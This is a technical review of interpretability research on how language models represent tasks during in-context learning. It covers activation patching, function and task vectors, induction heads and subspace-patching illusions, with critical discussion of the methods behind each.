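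If demonstrations raise the relevant probability from 10% to 60% and the patched run reaches 65%, the patch preserves 55/50, or 110%, of the effect. Across the eight transformers, same-category patches preserved 113.8% of the effect on average, and different-category patches preserved 0.9%. Same-category figures ranged from 89.2% in Falcon-7B to 148.6% in OPT-1.3B.

For bindings, Kim used a whole-state swap like that of Tao and colleagues. One prompt paired Tim with basketball and another paired him with tennis. Kim took the final token's full vector from the basketball prompt, after layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B, and placed it in the tennis prompt. The model then answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. By contrast, when Kim moved the schema from a food prompt to a sport prompt, the output shifted towards food in every trial.

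Kim calls this a double dissociation, which normally means that one intervention disrupts function A and spares B, while another disrupts B and spares A. The experiments don't quite have that form. Swapping the full vector also moves everything earlier MLPs have added to it, so the binding patch includes the supposed schema. The two success rates also use different standards. The schema patch succeeds if food words become more probable, while the binding patch succeeds only if one specific word becomes the most probable. The binding test is harder, so its lower success rate (62%, compared with 100% for the schema patch) is not surprising.

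The location of the patches is a bigger problem. A late MLP adds its output to the stream that the output layer reads, with few layers in between. Suppose the MLP's output only raises the score of "pizza". Kim measured the food category by adding up the probabilities of about 50 food words, so this patch would count as a successful transfer of "this is a food task" even though it transferred only a word. Tao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because the expected output, "cat", isn't available in the source prompt.

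Some of Kim's other results point towards output words too. In OPT-1.3B, a probe could identify the type of task perfectly from layer 12 onwards, and the logit lens showed the largest improvement in the correct answer's rank at layer 19. The patches were effective around layer 19 and much weaker at 50% to 70% of the model's depth, where the difference between same-category and different-category preservation averaged 23.1 points, compared with 112.4 in the later range. So the patches start to work well when the answer becomes visible as a word, several layers after the task type becomes readable. (One caveat is that a single middle-layer MLP may contribute only a small part of a representation that the full stream already holds.)

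The best evidence for a schema comes from a different test, in which Kim extracted a vector from prompts that pair animals with their sounds and added it to prompts with no demonstrations. In Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the correct sound rose from 0.32% to 68.5%. A random vector of the same length raised it only to 2.40%. Since the correct sound depends on the animal, a vector that just promoted one word shouldn't do this well. Kim also reports that the vectors worked for pairs not in the demonstrations used to build them. These models therefore probably have something like a transferable task representation, even though the 113.8% figure is poor evidence for it.

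#### The link with prior knowledge

Kim found that schema transfer was stronger on tasks where the model had less prior knowledge of the answer. The schema score, which is same-category minus different-category preservation, averaged 112.0% on low-prior tasks and 68.6% on high-prior ones. Across 28 combinations of task and model, the rank correlation between prior knowledge and the score was -0.596. Kim interprets this to mean that the model relies on the schema when it has no prior knowledge and combines the two when it has some.

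This is hard to interpret because the score's denominator is the improvement from the demonstrations, which varies between tasks. If demonstrations raise a probability by 10 points and a patch raises it by 52, preservation is 520%. On a letter-to-number task, where prior knowledge should be close to zero, the score ranged from 72% in Falcon-7B to 520% in OPT-1.3B. With that much spread on one task, the averages might reflect small denominators as much as different mechanisms.

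For bindings, it is unclear even whether strong prior expectations about the target help or hinder patching. In *Task Schema and Binding*, Kim argues that such expectations are hard to override, and reports a regression that predicts with 90% accuracy which binding patches succeed, mostly from the target's initial probability. But one part of the paper gives success rates of 83.3% for high-prior items and 41.7% for low-prior items, and another part reverses the two figures.

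Kim attributes most binding failures to attention going to the wrong demonstration, because in 8 of 11 failures the model gave another demonstration's output. None of the 11 matched the answer the model would have given without demonstrations. Eleven cases is a small sample, and the explanation also fits poorly with the swap, since nearly all the attention that could go wrong has already happened by the end of layer 22. A more natural question is why a swap so close to the output works only 62% of the time. Perhaps the source run often didn't favour "basketball" strongly enough, which would fit with Kim's finding that larger source vectors transferred better.

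### States that the model would never produce

Patching assumes that the patched network still works normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this assumption often fails, because interventions can create states that no real prompt would produce.

Grant and colleagues' simplest example has two dimensions. Suppose a class's natural states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher replaces only the first coordinate of a state. With a source state at (1, 0) and a receiving state at (0, 1), the patched state is (1, 1). It is about 1.41 from the centre, so it lies outside the disc, though both original states were inside. They prove that patching can produce a state outside the natural region for every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three methods in practice: adding the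 mean difference between two classes, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few features), and swapping a learned part of the state. All three produced states further from the natural distribution than natural states are from one another.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies a state by a matrix *W*, any change *v* with *Wv* = 0 has no effect on that layer's result. Grant and colleagues call others pernicious because they activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. They built a small network with three hidden units in which natural examples of class A activate the first or second unit and examples of class B activate none. When they added the average difference between the classes to B examples, the network classified them as A. However, one of these examples was classified as A only through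 the third unit, which no natural input activates. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the intervention had reproduced the normal route to A.

The experiment with "true" and "cat" swaps in a whole vector from a real run, so the patched vector isn't a mixture of two states. In the disc example, a whole-state swap would replace (0, 1) with (1, 0), which is a natural state. Grant and colleagues' geometric argument therefore doesn't apply to the vector at the moment of the patch, and their measurements don't include swaps of this kind.

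This concern applies in a weaker form one layer later. The patched vector comes from a "true"/"false" prompt, but the final token's attention heads now read from a "cat"/"dog" prompt. No natural run has that combination, so a hidden pathway remains possible. For example, the vector might encode that the labels are "true" and "false", which would contradict every demonstration in the "cat"/"dog" prompt.

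Researchers can check for this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' responses, measures how far a patched state *a* is from the states collected in normal runs:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average natural state and $\Sigma$ its covariance, so *D* measures distance from the average in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. The library flags states with *D* above 2, and treats them as pernicious if the patch is at least 10% as large as the original difference between the runs. In *k* dimensions, an ordinary Gaussian state has a *D* of about $\sqrt{k}$, so without rescaling, a threshold of 2 would flag almost any state with more than a few dimensions. For a whole-state swap, measuring the distance a few layers after the patch would also be more useful, since the vector passes the test at the patched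 layer by construction.

Another approach is to test whether a second, equally unnatural patch has the same effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this with Gemma 3 at two neighbouring positions, where the states before patching were almost identical to the clean ones (cosine similarity 0.999 in both cases). Patching one position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence, and patching the other restored nothing (-1.4%). Unnaturalness alone can't explain such a difference. Tao and colleagues' early-layer patches in Gemma-7B provide a similar comparison. These patches also combine a vector from one prompt with the context of another, but the model still outputs "dog".

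Grant and colleagues' remedy is to train the intervention to produce more natural states, by penalising the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a synthetic task, this cut a measure of divergence along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy, and the interventions generalised better to new classes. They caution that smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't eliminate it. A whole-state swap can't use this penalty because it has no trainable part.

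### Can a flexible enough map fit anything?

Interventions with a trainable part raise a different worry. In distributed alignment search, a researcher learns an invertible map from the model's state to new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between two runs and maps the result back. Training adjusts the map until swaps change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is again the share of interventions on which the model and the algorithm agree.

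Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, such a match always exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs always lead to different states at every layer.
- Every layer has some state that would produce each possible output.
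- The order of steps in the algorithm can be matched to the order of layers.
- The network solves the task.

Since every input leaves a distinct state, a sufficiently complicated map can identify which two inputs a swap is combining and send the result to whichever state produces the required output. The map then performs the computation itself, and the network only has to keep inputs distinguishable and produce the outputs.

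Sutter and colleagues tested whether such a map can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Omar and Lena went to the shop. Lena gave a coin to", where the right continuation is "Omar". The proposed algorithm first works out which of the two names the second sentence repeats, then chooses the other. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps matched the model's ability much more closely. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, the later layers appeared to have lost some of the relevant variables when tested with linear maps, but not with non-linear ones.

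The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the learned map failed. So one reply to the objection is to test every learned map on new data. Another is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this restriction by noting that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable.

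But linear maps can also find features that the model doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". If a linear map picks out a coordinate at 45 degrees to both the neuron and the verb direction, swapping that coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" also moves the state along the verb direction, and the verb changes. The model doesn't use gender to choose between "is" and "are", but the swap makes it look as though it does. In real models, learned linear maps with only slightly more freedom than a rotation found false features of this kind in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

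None of this applies directly to a whole-state swap, which has no map to learn. Tao and colleagues replace every coordinate with the corresponding one from the source run. They choose only the layer, and choosing among 28 layers leaves little room for overfitting, particularly when the flips occur in adjacent ones. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) found that in Pythia 1B, directions learned by distributed alignment search failed on sentences unlike those in the training set, while ordinary patching gave consistent scores on both sets of sentences.

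Swapping the whole state is less precise than using a learned map, which tries to isolate one variable. The swap moves everything in the final token's state, including the topic of the sentences and the label words of the source prompt. This is why re-solving became a possibility. Researchers can reduce the problem by patching only a subspace of the state, but then they have to choose the subspace, which raises both objections again.

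### Newer models

The newest model Tao and colleagues studied is Llama-3.1-70B, from 2024. There is no known replication of their cross-label swap on later models.

Gao and Gao's study comes closest to this. They used the base versions of Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and moved activations between "twin prompts", which are identical token for token except in one span. A twin might have a query of the other class, or have "foo" and "bar" exchanged throughout. Another kind replaces one demonstration's sentence with a different sentence of the same class and length. This replacement shouldn't change the answer, so it directly tests whether patching itself does damage. Twins also reduce the mismatch between the patched activation and its new surroundings, because the two prompts are nearly the same.

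However, they usually patched the outputs of particular heads, or the keys and values at label tokens, instead of the final token's entire vector. Their twin prompts with a new query also keep the same demonstrations and the same two label words, so a patch that turned "foo" into "bar" could have carried either the class or the word. Running the experiment with "true" and "cat" at every layer would settle which it was for these models, if it added a set of source prompts whose answer agrees with the receiving prompt's. On Tao and colleagues' account, patches from the extra prompts should leave "dog" unchanged through layer 20 or its equivalent, and then produce "false".

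## Moving a task representation from one prompt to another

Swapping in the final token's state from another prompt makes the model answer that prompt's query. Researchers have also tried to transfer the task itself, so that the model applies it to whatever query follows. If this works, a vector made from prompts about opposites should produce "cold" after "hot" and "slow" after "fast".

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) averaged GPT-J's state at the final token over many few-shot prompts for antonyms, then added the average to prompts that contained a new word and no demonstrations. At layer 12, this made the model give the right antonym 24.3% of the time. The effect is weak, perhaps because the average state also contains a lot of information unrelated to antonyms, so they next looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task.

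### How to make a function vector

Let $a_{\ell j}(p)$ be the vector that head *j* in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream at the final token of prompt *p*. The first step is to average each head's output over a set $P_t$ of few-shot prompts for task *t*, all of which the model answers correctly:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts end with different queries, so anything specific to one query should mostly average out.

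To find out which heads matter, Todd and colleagues shuffled the labels within each prompt, so that the demonstrations might pair "hot" with "slow". They then replaced one head's output with its average and measured the gain in the probability of the right answer *y*:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to *y*, and CIE stands for causal indirect effect. If restoring one head raises the probability of "cold" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The average score over prompts and tasks gives a ranking of all the heads. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best ones, the set $\mathcal{A}$:

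$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The method uses the same heads for every task, and only their average outputs change. It used 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, the selected heads attend mainly to the demonstrations' label tokens. The last step is to add $v_t$ to the final token's residual stream in a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

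| Model | No demonstrations | With function vector | Shuffled labels | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six word-mapping tasks, such as antonyms and capitals. They count only queries that the model gets right with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's ability the vector restores. Using the average of GPT-J's whole state instead gave 9.5% on the same tasks with no demonstrations. The vectors also worked in ordinary text. When GPT-J continued a sentence about what a word means, the antonym vector raised the share of answers containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

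The vectors stopped working in late layers. A vector that only raised the scores of certain words should still work there, because the output layer is close. Todd and colleagues therefore think a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing at about the same time, with a different method. They replaced the final token's whole state instead of adding to it. To stop the state from containing the answer, they took it from a prompt with a dummy query. For a task that maps fruit and vegetables to colours, the demonstrations might end with "plum", and the researcher would patch the resulting state into a prompt that contains only "corn" and an arrow. If *S* is the set of demonstrations and *x* the real query, the idea is that

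$$T([S, x]) \approx f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

where *T* is the model's normal few-shot output, $\theta(S)$ is the state from the dummy prompt, called a task vector, and *f* is the rest of the network. Over 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80 to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy, while the same prompts without the patch reached 10 to 20%.

Hendel and colleagues also patched in vectors while the prompt contained demonstrations of a different task. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task with "-ing" forms, LLaMA produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it gave the answer for the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. So the vector can override demonstrations that the model can still attend to.

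This is slightly at odds with Tao and colleagues' swaps between prompts with different label words. If a patch had moved an instruction that included the labels "true" and "false", the museum prompt should have ended in "false", but that wasn't the typical output at any layer. A vector for such a task may specify the judgement, while the demonstrations determine the label word. Hendel and colleagues' tasks can't settle this because they have natural answers like "going" or "Paris" rather than arbitrary labels.

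Later researchers have changed how the heads are chosen and combined. In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate weight for each head by gradient descent. They also found that earlier kinds of vector failed to preserve the task in a small GPT-2 trained on numerical regression. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) picked the heads whose output differs most from a prediction based on average attention. Their method needs only one forward pass and transfers tasks about as well as the slower search.

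### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, were the older explanation of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the CIE from Todd and colleagues' method. The induction score is how strongly a head attends to the token it would have to copy, measured on repeated random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues had also used.

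The top 2% of heads by induction score were mostly different from the top 2% by function-vector score. Seven models had no overlap, and the others had 5 to 15%. However, function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa. Removing the best induction heads therefore also removes some fairly good function-vector heads, which would make induction look more important than it is. To correct for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They replaced each removed head's output with its average and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each.

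In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, and the gap between induction and function-vector heads grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally. But by Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token of a text, induction heads mattered more in models above 345 million parameters. Part of the old disagreement was therefore about how to define in-context learning.

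The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because their score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot tasks, although Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing. Copying also helps little with many of these tasks. For example, if the demonstrations give the capitals of ten countries, the capital of an eleventh isn't in the prompt to be copied.

Both scores could also miss the heads in Gao and Gao's lookup account. A head that copies "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones has an average output that favours neither word, so restoring the average wouldn't help the model choose. The induction score uses random tokens, which have no classes to match, so it could miss the head as well. The result counts against literal copying as the main mechanism, but it is weaker evidence against lookup by class.

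Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads started as induction heads and lost that behaviour later in training. They never saw the reverse, and they speculate that learning induction first helps models learn the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

### How demonstrations add up

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, so their method doesn't show what each demonstration contributes to a particular vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea directly in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), mainly in Gemma 2 2B.

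For a prompt with *n* demonstrations, they summed the outputs of the function-vector heads at the final token to get $v_{\mathrm{FV}}$. They then ran the prompt again *n* times. In run *i*, the final token could attend only to demonstration *i* and the query, which gave a smaller vector $v_i$. Finally, they fitted

$$v_{\mathrm{FV}} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

by least squares, with one weight for each position in the prompt, shared across many prompts. The fitted vector had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the real one, and the mean R² was at least 0.875. When they added the fitted vectors to prompts with no demonstrations, these recovered most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy.

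Some of this follows from an attention head's output already being a weighted sum over positions. But each head has its own attention weights, which change from prompt to prompt, so it isn't obvious that a single number per position would work for all of them.

Some demonstrations are ambiguous. If the task is to give the past tense, "cut → cut" also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "walk → walked" doesn't. Wang and colleagues built prompts with two ambiguous demonstrations for every clear one. In one past-tense set with ten demonstrations, the three clear ones received 61% of the attention that the intact model's function-vector heads paid to demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues prevented the demonstrations from exchanging information, that share was 32%.

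Information from earlier demonstrations could improve the function vector in two ways. It could change where the heads attend (routing, through the query and key vectors) or what they bring back (content, through the value vectors). To separate these, Wang and colleagues took each part either from the intact model or from the one in which demonstrations were isolated, and measured the accuracy *F* that the resulting vector produced. With 1 for intact and 0 for isolated, and routing first, this gives four numbers. They credited routing with its average gain over the two settings of content:

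$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

The formula for content, $\phi_V$, swaps the two roles. Suppose accuracy is 40% with both parts isolated, 60% with only routing intact, 45% with only content intact and 70% with both intact. Routing then gets half of 20 plus half of 25, or 22.5 points, and content gets 7.5, which add up to the full gain of 30 points. In the experiments, routing usually contributed more than content and almost always helped. Changes to content sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

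In most of the ambiguous tasks, the demonstrations themselves determined which of them got attention, and replacing the query mainly changed how much they got in total. The query mattered more for capitalisation. This differs from Gao and Gao's lookup, in which heads attend to demonstrations that resemble the query. Both findings could be right, since Wang and colleagues studied word mappings, where every demonstration shows the same rule, and Gao and Gao studied two-class labelling, where only demonstrations of the query's class show the right label.

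### Instructions and answers

A single antonym vector works for many queries, so it must be closer to an instruction than an answer. In terms of $z = g(d, s)$, the function vector would summarise the demonstrations *d*, and the model would still have to combine it with the query *s* to get *z*. The model could therefore form a representation of the instruction first, then one of the answer.

The words that the output layer ranks highest when applied to a function vector are only weak evidence for this. Hendel and colleagues found "English" among the top ten words for French-to-English translation, although it never appeared in the prompt. Todd and colleagues found that the vectors often encode the kind of word the task produces. But when they rebuilt a vector from those words alone, it didn't work as well, so the rest of the vector also matters.

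*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared steering with the logit lens in 72 cases, pairing 12 tasks with 6 models (base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). Each steering vector was the average final-token state on few-shot prompts minus the average on prompts without demonstrations. A case counted as steerable if the vector gave more than 10% accuracy at the best layer and strength. It counted as decodable if, at some layer, the logit lens ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 10% of prompts.

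| | Steerable | Not steerable |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found 10 cases where steering worked but the answer was not readable, and only 3 of the reverse, which was the kind Nadaf had expected to find. Function vectors worked best when added at early layers, while answers became readable only at late ones. Even for vectors with over 90% accuracy, the output layer gave high scores mostly to meaningless tokens. Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions for a computation.

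The conclusion is plausible, but the ten cases are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The lens was applied to runs without steering, so it tested whether the answer was already present before the vector was added. The scoring was also stricter for the lens, which had to show the word's first token immediately, while steering counted as successful if the right word appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens.

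For example, on capitals in the Llama base model, steering reached 88.0%, while the lens peaked at 5.6% at layer 32. Layer 32 is the last layer, where the lens is the model's own output, so the right first token was missing from the model's ten most likely continuations for about 94% of prompts like "The capital of France is". The model probably knows these capitals. It's more likely that it starts its answer with another token, or that the test looked for the wrong form of the word.

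When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered runs, it still found the right capital in at most 7.8% of prompts at any layer. If the last layer was included, the first-token test must be missing most of the correct answers that the substring test accepts. In Mistral, by contrast, steering on object colours raised the lens's score from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf interprets this difference as one of mechanism between model families, but differences in how the models begin their answers could explain some of it.

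Better decoders made some of the steerable but unreadable cases readable. The comparison with a tuned lens starts from 14 such cases instead of 10, and the lens made only one readable, raising it from 4.7% to 12.8%. This lens was a restricted version that can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them, so it would miss an answer that a layer stores in a different direction. A small neural network, trained as a probe on labelled answers, made 5 of the original 10 cases readable. For first letters in the tuned Gemma model, the probe reached 91.2%, compared with 34.6% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

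For object colours, the control did at least as well as the probe, which had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time in all six models. There are so few common colours that ten guesses can include the right one without any information about the object. No decoder could read the remaining five cases, but three of them involve colours, where this test can hardly detect anything.

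### Patching a small part of the state

A final token's vector in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the task might occupy only a few of them. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, start from a regression model in which this is true by assumption. Each demonstration has an input $x_i$ with *d* coordinates and a numerical label $y_i = \langle w, x_i \rangle$. The tasks differ only in *r* directions, so that

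$$w = U\beta, \qquad y_i = \langle \beta,\, U^\top x_i \rangle$$

where *U* is a $d \times r$ matrix with orthonormal columns and *r* is much smaller than *d*. A learner who knew *U* would only have to estimate the *r* numbers in $\beta$.

Tang and colleagues prove that ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights, splits exactly into two parts even if it doesn't know *U*:

$$f(x) = z^\top \hat\beta + \Delta(x), \qquad z = U^\top x$$

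The term $z^\top \hat\beta$ is regression within the *r* directions, and $\Delta$ is leakage from the others. If the two sets of directions are uncorrelated, then with *M* demonstrations the error in $\hat\beta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{r + \log(1/\delta)}/M$ with probability $1-\delta$, a bound that doesn't include the full dimension *d*. The leakage shrinks more slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$, and depends on how much the irrelevant coordinates vary.

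None of this shows that a language model works the same way, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. It does suggest an experiment. They took 34 factual relations, such as country to capital, and gave Llama 3 8B prompts with 12 demonstrations. A corrupted version of each prompt had an inconsistent relation, for instance because the labels were shuffled. Let *P* be the projection onto the chosen subspace. The patch is

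$$\tilde r = r^{\mathrm{corr}} + P\,(r^{\mathrm{clean}} - r^{\mathrm{corr}})$$

so it copies the clean run's final-token state inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone. They applied it at layer 30 of 32.

| Patch | Accuracy | Share of gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole state | 65.5% | 98.1% |
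| Clean prompt | 66.0% | 100% |

The subspace had an estimated 68 to 74 dimensions across prompts with different numbers of demonstrations. In another test, Tang and colleagues patched the subspace from a prompt for one relation into a prompt for another, and the model followed the patched-in relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% with one from an unrelated task, both close to the 2.5% without a patch.

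How they found the subspace affects what the 78.8% means. They looked for directions in the state that vary together with the output layer's vectors for the correct answers. These directions predict the answer word, and only two layers remained after the patch. In the clean run for "France", the state at layer 30 probably already favours "Paris", so the patch could simply carry "Paris" across, as with Kim's late MLP patches. If so, the result shows that late answer information is compact, but tells us little about how the model represents the relation. A test with a dummy query, like Hendel and colleagues', would show whether the patch carries the relation or just the answer.

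The other 4,023 dimensions also carry useful information. In a follow-up, Tang and colleagues split the change that demonstrations cause in the representation into the part inside the subspace and the part outside it, then added each part to prompts without demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations used to produce the change rose from 1 to 12, accuracy rose from 51% to about 66% with the part inside the subspace and from 39% to 58% with the part outside it.

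In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this difficulty. In their main task, a reverse dictionary, the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to answer "moon". They looked for a subspace in which concepts keep the same arrangement from the middle layers to the late ones, and they did not use the answers' output vectors to find it. In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, patching this subspace was most effective around layer 40. It restored 90.9% of the lost log-probability when the demonstrations' descriptions were corrupted and 87.8% when their labels were. When the query was corrupted, patching at about layer 42 restored 98.2%.

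A patch made about 40 layers before the output is less likely to be just an output word. Xu and colleagues also took the difference between two concepts under one set of demonstrations, rotated it to fit another set, and used it to shift the model's preference from one concept's word to the other's. This worked nearly as well as using a difference from the same prompt. The patch with a corrupted query has to supply "moon" itself, so this subspace seems to hold answers as well as task information. It may be closer to Tao and colleagues' answer representation than to a function vector.

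### An illusion in subspace patching

Patching part of a state can also open the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues warn about. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda show how this happens with two directions. One is disconnected, like the gender neuron in *Parasite Features*, so it differs between the two prompts but has no effect on anything later. The other is dormant. It could change the output, but it has the same value in both prompts. Their average direction is

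$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(v_{\mathrm{disconnected}} + v_{\mathrm{dormant}})$$

Suppose a component's state has two coordinates. The state is (4, 0) after the cake sentence and (0, 0) after the soup sentence. The first coordinate has no effect on later layers, and each unit of the second adds 1 nat to the margin for "foo". The second coordinate is always 0, so this component does not affect the model's choice, which depends on other parts of the model.

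Now patch from cake to soup along *v*, which points at 45 degrees between the axes. The cake state's projection on *v* is $4/\sqrt2$ and the soup state's is 0, so the patched state is

$$(0,0) + \frac{4}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2} = (2,2)$$

The second coordinate is now 2, and the margin for "foo" has risen by 2 nats. Patching the whole state would have given (4, 0) and changed nothing, even though the rise makes it look as if *v* encodes pleasantness and the model uses it.

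Makelov and colleagues found real cases in MLP layers. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, although earlier work had found that the MLP layer contributed almost nothing to the task. MLP layers are especially prone to this because their hidden states have many directions that the layer's output matrix ignores. The residual stream, which both Tang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues patched, is less prone to it.

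Tang and colleagues cite the illusion and offer their controls as a reply, but the random subspaces don't help much. In the toy example, most other directions in a large space would also have little effect, yet *v* would still be an illusion. And a random set of 73 directions out of 4,096 captures on average only about 1.8% of the squared length of any change, so it would probably fail whether or not the paper's result was an illusion.

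The whole-state and remainder patches are more informative. In the toy example, patching everything except *v* gives (2, −2), which lowers the margin by 2 nats and cancels the false effect. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the whole-state patch restored nearly all the accuracy, and the remainder patch left it unchanged. If their result were purely an illusion of this kind, the whole-state patch should have done nothing and the remainder patch should have pushed accuracy below 40%. So the 73 dimensions probably carry information that the model uses, even if that information is mostly the answer word.

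When Xu and colleagues deleted their subspace, the log-probability of the right word fell by more than 1 at the most affected layers. When they kept only the subspace, the model preserved most of its performance. An illusory direction could pass both tests. Deleting *v* from the cake state leaves (2, −2), so the margin falls, and keeping only *v* gives (2, 2), so the margin rises. Their method of choosing the subspace is a better safeguard against the illusion, because they looked for directions along which concepts differ consistently across layers, and concepts hardly differ along a dormant direction. The illusion is a greater risk when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most.

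### Replacing many positions at once

Cheng and Zhang report results that seem to directly contradict all this. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct five demonstrations of one of eight tasks, such as writing a word in capitals, repeating it or doubling a number. A centroid probe at the last token of the last demonstration identified the task with 100% accuracy. But replacing the state at that token with the average state from another task never made the model switch to that task, at any of the 28 layers. The same replacement at the query's first token also failed every time.

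Replacing the representations at many positions together sometimes worked. One test moved the capitals task at layer 8 into prompts that demonstrated repetition. Replacing all the demonstration tokens made the model switch tasks in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the outputs did so in 94%, and replacing only the inputs never did. This was one of the best task pairs. The mean switching rate over all 56 pairs was 16.7%, and 40 pairs were below 10%.

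Cheng and Zhang tested their idea that the output tokens encode a template by moving representations between tasks with the same operation but different formats. This never worked from plain capitals to capitals followed by a full stop, or from giving a word's length as "5" to giving it as "five". It worked 90% of the time between "word word" and "word, word", and 95 to 100% of the time between versions of a sentiment task with different label words.

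The template account doesn't fully explain its own best example. The transfer was nearly perfect even though the output forms differ, since capitals produce one word and repetition produces two. The form "one word" also doesn't specify capitals. Some of the successes may be trivial. Moving capitals into the doubling task succeeded every time, but digits have no capitals, so a model that just repeated "5" would presumably get full credit. And when Cheng and Zhang shuffled the replaced states among positions, the capitals-to-repetition rate was still 55% according to their table, although the text describes this control as giving zero. The results do show that information about the task is spread over many output tokens, but it is less certain what that information consists of.

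The failure at single positions doesn't contradict the experiments with function vectors or Tao and colleagues' swaps, because Cheng and Zhang never replaced the state at the final token. Changing the last demonstration leaves four others that the final token can still attend to. If the demonstrations' effects add up roughly as Wang and colleagues found, replacing one in five would alter only a fraction of the total. That total ends up at the final token, not at the query's first token. Adding noise at the query's first token ruined between 53% and 100% of answers in the first half of the network, but that may only be because the noise removed the information about which word to capitalise.

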